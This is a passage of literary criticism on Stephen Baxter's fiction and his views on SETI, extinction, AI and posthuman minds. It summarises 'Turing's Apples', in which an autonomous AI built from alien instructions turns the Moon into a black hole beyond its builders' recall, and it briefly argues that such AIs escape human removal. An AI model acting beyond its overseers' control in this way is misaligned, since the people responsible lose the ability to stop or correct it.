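In "Turing's Apples" (2008) a machine spreads without travelling. Baxter published the story while he was becoming involved in SETI, and its search methods are close to real ones. An antenna on the far side of the Moon, where the Moon blocks radio noise from the Earth, picks up a signal from the direction of the Eagle Nebula, about six thousand light years away. Visions of Paradise's *The Year's Best Science Fiction (26th volume), part one* (2011) describes the signal as lasting one second, repeating once a year like the beam of a lighthouse, and holding more data than the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

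The story follows two brothers, one of whom, Wilson, works on the signal and is obsessed with it. James Trimarco, reviewing the story in Strange Horizons, places him among the cold-hearted scientists who have appeared in science fiction since *Frankenstein*. In a scene quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Poetry of SETI* (2010), Wilson explains to his brother how to measure the complexity of a message without understanding it.

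The method comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information. You first count how often each symbol occurs. Then you ask how well one symbol predicts the next (in English, a Q makes a U almost certain), then how well two symbols predict a third, and so on. At each order n you calculate the average uncertainty that remains about the next symbol:

hₙ = −Σ p(x₁…xₙ) log₂ p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Here p(x₁…xₙ) is how often a particular run of n symbols occurs, and the second probability is the chance of its last symbol given the ones before it. The uncertainty falls until longer runs stop improving the prediction, and then it levels off. Wilson says that dolphin languages reach the third or fourth order and human languages the eighth or ninth. The signal reaches about the thirtieth. He imagines sentences with quadruple negatives and overlapping clauses, and agrees with his brother that the senders must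 be smarter than we are.

There are two problems with this. The first is the amount of data required. With an alphabet of 26 letters there are about 3 × 10⁴² possible runs of thirty letters, and no message could contain enough of them to count. With only two symbols there are about a billion, and a message longer than an encyclopaedia might just contain enough. The second problem is that software also has long-range structure. A program may open a bracket on one page and close it fifty pages later. Wilson treats the figure as evidence of a richer language, but a message that contained software could produce it too.

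The signal contains instructions that ultimately lead people to build an autonomous AI on the Moon, and the AI starts turning the Moon into a time capsule in the form of a black hole (Fraknoi, 2026, *A Selection of Science Fiction Stories with Reasonable Science about SETI, Techno-signatures*).

A black hole holds as much information as any object of its size can, according to Bekenstein's limit, the formula behind Baxter's planetarium paper. This suggests one reason for choosing one. A black hole with the mass of the Moon would be about a fifth of a millimetre across, and the formula gives it a capacity of some 2 × 10⁶² bits, around ten trillion times what the Moon's atoms could store as ordinary matter. It would last for something like 10⁴⁵ years. Nobody knows how to read anything back out of a black hole, but it still suits senders who care more about keeping a record than about consulting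 it. Wilson's team learns that the senders have cultural records going back a million years and still think of themselves as a young species, in awe of older ones near the centre of the Galaxy.

The AI is using the Moon because it needs mass and the Moon is the nearest convenient source, not to attack anyone. The people who decided to build the AI were the only ones who ever had control over it, and they gave up that control by building it. They couldn't call it off even if they regretted it, because a message to them and a reply would take twelve thousand years.

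Centauri Dreams compares the story with Fred Hoyle's *A for Andromeda* (1962), in which scientists also build something from instructions in a signal without knowing whether it is safe. As a way of spreading through the Galaxy, the method is extraordinarily cheap. The senders pay for a transmitter, and whoever receives the signal supplies the factory and the raw materials. It does depend on there being somebody to receive it. A self-replicating probe can settle an empty planetary system, but a message can't, so in a universe like that of *Manifold: Time*, where intelligent life hardly ever evolves, the plan would fail completely. (In *The Long Cosmos*, written with Pratchett, people again build a mind from an alien message, and it turns out much better.)

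### Baxter on real AI

Baxter has said far less about real artificial intelligence than about aliens. He gave his clearest answer about AI in Suffolk Libraries' interview *Stephen Baxter* (2023), while promoting his novel *Creation Node*. It was the first of three recent novels, followed by *Fortress Sol* (2024) and *Hearthspace* (2025). A line by the astronomer Carl Sagan about a universe with no beginning inspired *Creation Node*, which is set in 2255. Baxter wondered what kind of creatures might live in an infinitely old place, "and what they might want".

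When the interviewer asked how AI would develop and affect our lives, Baxter called it "the latest doom-soon scenario". He could see "hugely valuable uses" for it, such as modelling the climate, which he considered a much more urgent problem. He admitted that he might be a naive optimist, but pointed out that humanity had avoided an all-out nuclear war, which had felt like an imminent possibility when he was a teenager.

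Nuclear war is only a partial comparison. A warhead stays in its silo until somebody launches it, so people could avoid a war by restraining themselves and each other. Adam's Machines and the AI on the Moon act on their own, so people would have had to show restraint before building them or putting them to work. Also, if the war had happened, nobody would be around to discuss it, so survival is weaker evidence than it seems.

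In 2016 Baxter made a political argument that bears on the same problem. He criticised H. G. Wells for wanting a self-appointed scientific elite to run the world, and said that nobody should be trusted with that kind of power. He thought a world government could work only if people could remove it: "You've got to be able to vote the guy out." He didn't apply this to machines, but Aristotle would fail the test as surely as Earthshine does, because people who depend on Athena to hold up the shield can't dismiss it during the storm.

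## Human extinction and what might follow humanity

In a 1999 interview, available on Stephen Baxter's official website, the reviewer Tanya Brown asked him whether his recent books had become more pessimistic. He replied that optimism and pessimism depend on timescale. Predicting that humanity would be extinct in five years would surely be pessimistic. Giving it five million years might sound optimistic, until you remembered that the universe will last trillions of times longer, and perhaps forever. He also called the next century "probably the bottleneck". If people got through it and started to reach beyond the Earth, he didn't think there was any limit.

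Baxter was worried because population, food production and water use all seemed to him to be heading the wrong way, and people were "getting no smarter about dealing with it". These concerns don't rely on the Doomsday argument, which, according to Ansible, Baxter himself doesn't take seriously.

### Deep Future

Baxter discusses the dangers to humanity at length in *Deep Future* (2001), a book of essays that his official website lists as "fact, not fiction". He covers them roughly in chronological order. The jacket text in QBD's *Deep Future by Stephen Baxter* starts with ecological disaster in the twenty-first century and ends long after the last star has gone out. The dangers in between include the ageing Sun, which is slowly brightening and will probably overwhelm the Earth's climate in about a billion years. According to the publisher's summary on Schweitzer Online, people must settle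 the solar system and then take over the galaxy to survive.

The strength of that "must" depends on the danger. If the Sun is going to make the Earth uninhabitable, people will eventually have to leave, but they have plenty of time. Trouble in this century is a weaker reason to leave, because even a badly damaged Earth would be easier to live on than Mars. When Palmer asked about this, Baxter gave a better reason for going into space. He said people could move mining and energy generation off the planet and leave it to do what it is good at, "hosting the only biosphere we know of". The alternative "could be awful", he said, pointing to Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, a study of societies that had failed.

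Baxter wants this arrangement to support a growing civilisation, but growth would soon use up even a solar system's resources. If energy use rose by 2% a year, humanity would need the Sun's entire output in about fifteen hundred years. Moving industry into space would only postpone the limit, though such a long delay would still be very valuable.

A 2020 Goodreads review of *Deep Future* complains that Baxter gives near-term extinction "a perfunctory nod" and hurries on to the distant future. One reader's opinion is weak evidence about a book, but the complaint has some force because Baxter himself talked about a bottleneck, and everything in the later chapters depends on humanity getting through it.

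Could there really be no limit after that? The physicist Freeman Dyson gave the best-known argument for this in 1979. He assumed that a mind running at temperature T thinks at a rate proportional to T and uses power in proportion to T². Each thought then costs energy in proportion to T, so a mind that keeps cooling can think more and more cheaply. It also has to shed its waste heat, which is hard for a very cold object, so it must sleep for longer and longer periods. Suppose that its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall with time t as t^(−3/8). Then:

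total thoughts ∝ ∫ t^(−3/4) dt, which grows without limit

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−9/8) dt, which stays finite

Such a mind could think forever on a finite store of energy if space kept cooling towards absolute zero. But astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the acceleration continues at a steady rate, space will never get colder than about 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Each thought would then need a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store would allow only a finite number of thoughts. On present evidence there probably is such a limit, but it is so remote that it hardly affects Baxter's point about the bottleneck.

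### Civilisation fails

In *Titan* (1997), institutions decay long before the catastrophe. NASA loses a space shuttle, and the military takes over the American space programme. A repressive government then turns against science and officially denies that the Earth goes round the Sun, though it still flies military spaceplanes. A few people at NASA use leftover Apollo and shuttle hardware to send a last crew on a seven-year, one-way trip to Saturn's moon Titan, where a probe has found hints of life. While the crew are away, China tries to steer an asteroid into orbit as a threat but miscalculates, and the asteroid hits the Earth.

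Simon Bradshaw, writing in *Vector*, points out that Baxter had predicted the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in the first decade of the new century, and that it broke up in 2003. Baxter had based the prediction on NASA's own safety statistics and picked the oldest shuttle in the fleet. The slide into near-theocracy has no such basis, and Baxter has called *Titan* "an angry book". But the order of events is plausible, because a country that has broken up its civilian space agency is badly placed to deal with an asteroid.

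One astronaut, on a beach on Titan, wonders whether all of human history served only to bring her there with a canister of seeds. The novel then jumps billions of years ahead, when the Sun has swollen into a red giant and warmed Titan, and the last two members of the crew wake up there. Some readers take this for a dying hallucination. Bradshaw takes it literally, as a sign that life and intelligence continue somewhere even if the civilisation that sent the crew does not.

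In *Flood* (2008) the sea rises until it covers Mount Everest. Melting all the ice on Earth would raise the sea by only about 70 metres, and Everest is 8,850 metres high. Covering it would take more than three times the water now in the oceans, so Baxter brings the water up from the mantle, the layer of rock beneath the crust. Real mantle minerals contain a great deal of water, but it is chemically bound into the rock, and nobody knows of a way for it to escape within decades.

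Baxter told *Vector* that he meant the book as a more or less metaphorical reflection on climate change. He also hoped the characters would never learn whether humans had caused the flood, because the scientists lose their laboratories and everything else before they can find out. This idea is more useful than the flood itself, because a society under enough pressure may lose the ability to work out what is happening to it.

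Baxter had thought of the sequel, *Ark* (2009), first. Reading about Mars500, an experiment that locked volunteers in a mock spaceship, and watching *Big Brother*, he imagined fiercely competitive cadets who fight for places on a starship and then find themselves "stuck in a tank forever, with each other". They needed something to flee from, and the flood grew into a novel of its own. The voyage lasts about forty years. One of the crew becomes convinced that the ship is a computer simulation, a belief that returns to Baxter's planetarium idea but is presented here as a symptom of illness. The planet the travellers reach is a poor one, and they split up over whether to settle, go on or go home.

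As in *Moonseed*, a few people escape. The ark succeeds if what matters is the survival of the species, but it does nothing for nearly everyone who was alive when the water started to rise.

### Humanity changes or ends

*Evolution* (2002) follows one line of descent from a small primate called Purga, who lives among the dinosaurs, to our descendants 500 million years from now. Modern civilisation passes quickly and collapses. Later generations then lose their intelligence because it no longer pays for itself, and the last of them live in symbiosis with trees under a dying Sun. (Self-replicating robots that people sent to Mars outlast them.)

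The biology is reasonable up to a point. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its resting energy. Suppose a mutation for a smaller brain lets its carriers raise 0.1% more children, in a population of 100,000. If chance doesn't eliminate the mutation early on, it takes roughly (2/s) ln N generations to spread to everyone, where s is the advantage and N the population. That is about 23,000 generations, or half a million years, and Baxter allows tens of millions.

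But the fall of civilisation alone wouldn't make a smaller brain an advantage, because humans lived by hunting and gathering for most of their history and needed their intelligence to do it. Baxter's scenario also requires some of the survivors to settle into a life that is both safe and simple. In 2003, the year after the novel appeared, archaeologists on the Indonesian island of Flores found a small human relative that had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's and probably descended from larger-brained ancestors. The find is evidence that brains can shrink as a species evolves, but this relative still made stone tools, so it is only weak evidence that intelligence can be lost.

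Niall Harrison, in *Vector*, stresses that humans get little special treatment. Fewer than half the episodes concern humans and other great apes, and their share of the time covered is much smaller still. The process is not directed toward intelligence, so the disappearance of intelligence is not a failure.

In "Last Contact" (2007), humanity leaves no descendants because the universe itself ends. Caitlin, an astrophysicist, visits her mother, Maureen, in her garden three times between March and October. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has suddenly grown stronger and is tearing everything apart, beginning with the largest structures. It will destroy the Earth on 14 October. Physicists proposed this scenario, called the Big Rip, in 2003, with an example in which the universe ends in about 22 billion years and the Earth explodes about half an hour before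 the end. Baxter moves the event forward to his characters' lifetimes.

Meanwhile, after half a century of silence, messages arrive from alien civilisations all at once. Nobody can decode them, but at the end Maureen guesses that the aliens "were just saying goodbye". If the senders live at different distances, they must have known the date and timed their messages to arrive together. They were far ahead of us, but all they could do with their knowledge was send a message.

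In *The Thousand Earths* (2022), a traveller returns from the Andromeda galaxy after five million years. In another strand, a girl grows up on a small artificial world whose edges are crumbling on a known timetable.

### Joined minds

Baxter's other successors to humanity are joined minds, in which many linked people form a single mind or purpose. In *The Light of Other Days* (2000), which he wrote with Clarke, a company learns to open tiny wormholes (tunnels through space) and uses them as cameras. At first people can watch any place, and later any moment in the past, so nobody can keep a secret. Children grow up without expecting privacy, which makes it a fairly small step for some young people to link their brains through wormholes.

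Astronomers have already found a giant comet that will hit the Earth in about five hundred years and wipe out humanity. Looking back through the wormholes, people discover that billions of years ago another intelligent species faced an impact it couldn't survive. It buried microbes deep in the rock, and all life on the Earth comes from them. This is a very limited kind of survival, because the species saved life but nothing recognisable of itself.

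In *Coalescent* (2003), which Baxter wrote alone, humans form a collective without technology. George Poole discovers that he has a twin sister who belongs to a secretive Catholic order under Rome. Regina founded the order as the Roman Empire fell, to protect her family. Over some fifteen centuries in crowded tunnels, it has turned into a hive in which a few women have nearly all the babies and the rest help to raise them.

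The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out that a gene for this kind of helping can spread if rb > c, where c is the number of children the helper gives up, b is the number of extra children she enables someone else to have, and r is how closely she is related to those children, compared with her own. A full sister is as closely related to her as a daughter, so r is 1. A woman who gives up one child so that her mother can raise two more daughters therefore leaves more copies of her genes. If the daughters are her half-sisters, r is ½ and she breaks even.

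Sixty generations is not much time for natural selection, so the hive must have developed mostly through custom. That suits Baxter's main interest, emergence, in which many small decisions produce large patterns that nobody planned. In an essay on his official website, he says that we all already belong to "mass, mindless systems", such as traffic jams and the economy. Regina never designed a hive, and no one is running it. Nobody could stop it by persuasion, because the women who make it up see only their own small part.

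"No More Stories" (2007) describes a commercial version of the same process. Simon, who sells genetically engineered goldfish, visits his dying mother and finds that the world beyond her house is disappearing. Companies like his sold gene-splicing to everyone, which eventually produced a single global consciousness, though no customer wanted to abolish humanity. His "mother" is a part of that consciousness that chose to live one human life.

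### Redeeming the past

*Transcendent* (2005) is about a collective mind that humans join deliberately. It exists half a million years from now, can do almost anything, and cannot bear the suffering of everyone who lived before it. The premise came from the 1945 letter that Clarke passed on to Baxter, in which Clarke had marked the words "must somehow redeem the past" and added that the phrase haunted him.

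In his 2005 essay on the series, Baxter says Stapledon wrote the letter to Haldane, but in his tribute to Clarke three years later, he says Haldane wrote it to Stapledon. The wording alone doesn't settle who wrote it, but Stapledon is the more likely author. Baxter quotes the passage at much greater length in the essay and treats the idea as Stapledon's throughout. Stapledon had also already used a similar idea in *Last and First Men*, in which the last human species tries to enter the minds of the past.

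In the essay, Baxter considers some of the ways a perfect future might redeem past suffering. Wiping out the past would be "morally vacuous". Making copies of the dead and giving them perfect lives, as the physicist Frank Tipler imagined a computer doing at the end of time, would be meaningless because the originals still suffered. The letter itself proposes a more modest option, a utopia that remembers everything, so that past misery becomes a valued part of the whole. That might make history better as a story, but it would not benefit a child who died in pain.

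The child's suffering can be redeemed only if something happens to her, which is presumably why the mass mind in *Transcendent* meddles with our present. But either the meddling replaces her old life and wipes out the past, or her old life still happened somewhere and the happier child is a copy. Baxter has rejected both outcomes, so the difficulty remains, and he himself describes the mass mind as "flawed".

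The present is 2047, when another Michael Poole is dealing with climate disasters. Preventing suffering in that period does not raise the puzzles that redeeming it does. Baxter wanted this part to be upbeat because he was tired of a debate that swung between denial and "a helpless listing of doomy possibilities", so he imagined a world that had mostly given up oil. He admitted that this was utopian because it assumed wise leadership from the United States.

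In *The Long Cosmos* (2016), written with Pratchett, people receive a message from the stars, "Join us", and humans and their cleverer posthuman relatives cooperate to build a computer the size of a continent in reply. Baxter had reason to return to such minds in his non-fiction book *The Science of Avatar* (2012), since the moon in James Cameron's film has one, made of linked trees.

### The charge of pessimism

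Jonathan McCalmont makes the most thorough case for Baxter as a pessimist in an essay in *Vector*. In his reading, the humans of the Xeelee novels keep trying to find a place for themselves in the universe by admiring its beauty, putting human consciousness at the centre of physics, creating new species and finally going to war with their gods. He argues that every attempt fails because there is no meaning to find, and that even the Xeelee are as lost as everyone else.

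In the interview in the same issue, Baxter called godlike descendants a cold consolation, but still a consolation. He was answering Harrison, who had contrasted the hopeful ending of *Stone Spring* (2010) with the bleakness of *Titan* and the Xeelee books and asked whether Baxter was mellowing. He wasn't replying to McCalmont, and the remark doesn't answer McCalmont's complaint about meaning very well, because godlike beings can lack meaning too. The Xeelee do, and the mind in *Transcendent* is powerful enough to be a god and is miserable. The consolation also depends on humanity having godlike descendants, but the descendants in *Evolution* aren't godlike and there are none in "Last Contact".

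It does answer a narrower charge, that Baxter's futures offer nothing at all. Even the Xeelee timeline, which reaches the "virtual extinction" of life made of ordinary matter, now continues for billions of years with the last humans on a hidden Earth. (Against this, when somebody asked Baxter to sum up his view of the world in six words, he wrote: "Big bang. No god. Fadeout. End.")

A better answer to McCalmont comes at the end of *Evolution*. When Lucy tells her mother, the palaeontologist Joan Useb, that Joan's view of life is godless, Joan asks, "isn't the story wonderful enough on its own?" Her answer gives people something to value without putting any meaning into the universe. McCalmont ends up close to this himself, as he thinks our lives overflow with meaning because we make it, through friends and the culture around us.

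Two other critics in the issue ask whether human characters can carry stories on such a scale. Gary K. Wolfe treats this as a problem of craft, and thinks Baxter's early characters are often little more than viewpoints. Adam Roberts sees the gap between one person and the whole cosmos as Baxter's real subject. He argues that the books should feel incomplete, because readers get a sense of vastness from never quite seeing the whole. This is a good defence of the long series, but it would also excuse thin characters by counting them as a success.

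Baxter had given Palmer his own explanation some years before. In hard science fiction, he said, the universe is an active character, like the gods in Greek myth, and "that crowds out humanity a bit". He added that the stories that work always have sympathetic characters. Of the three recent stories Wolfe examines, his favourite is "Last Contact", which has two characters and is set in a garden. By October Caitlin has nothing left to investigate, and she goes to be with her mother.
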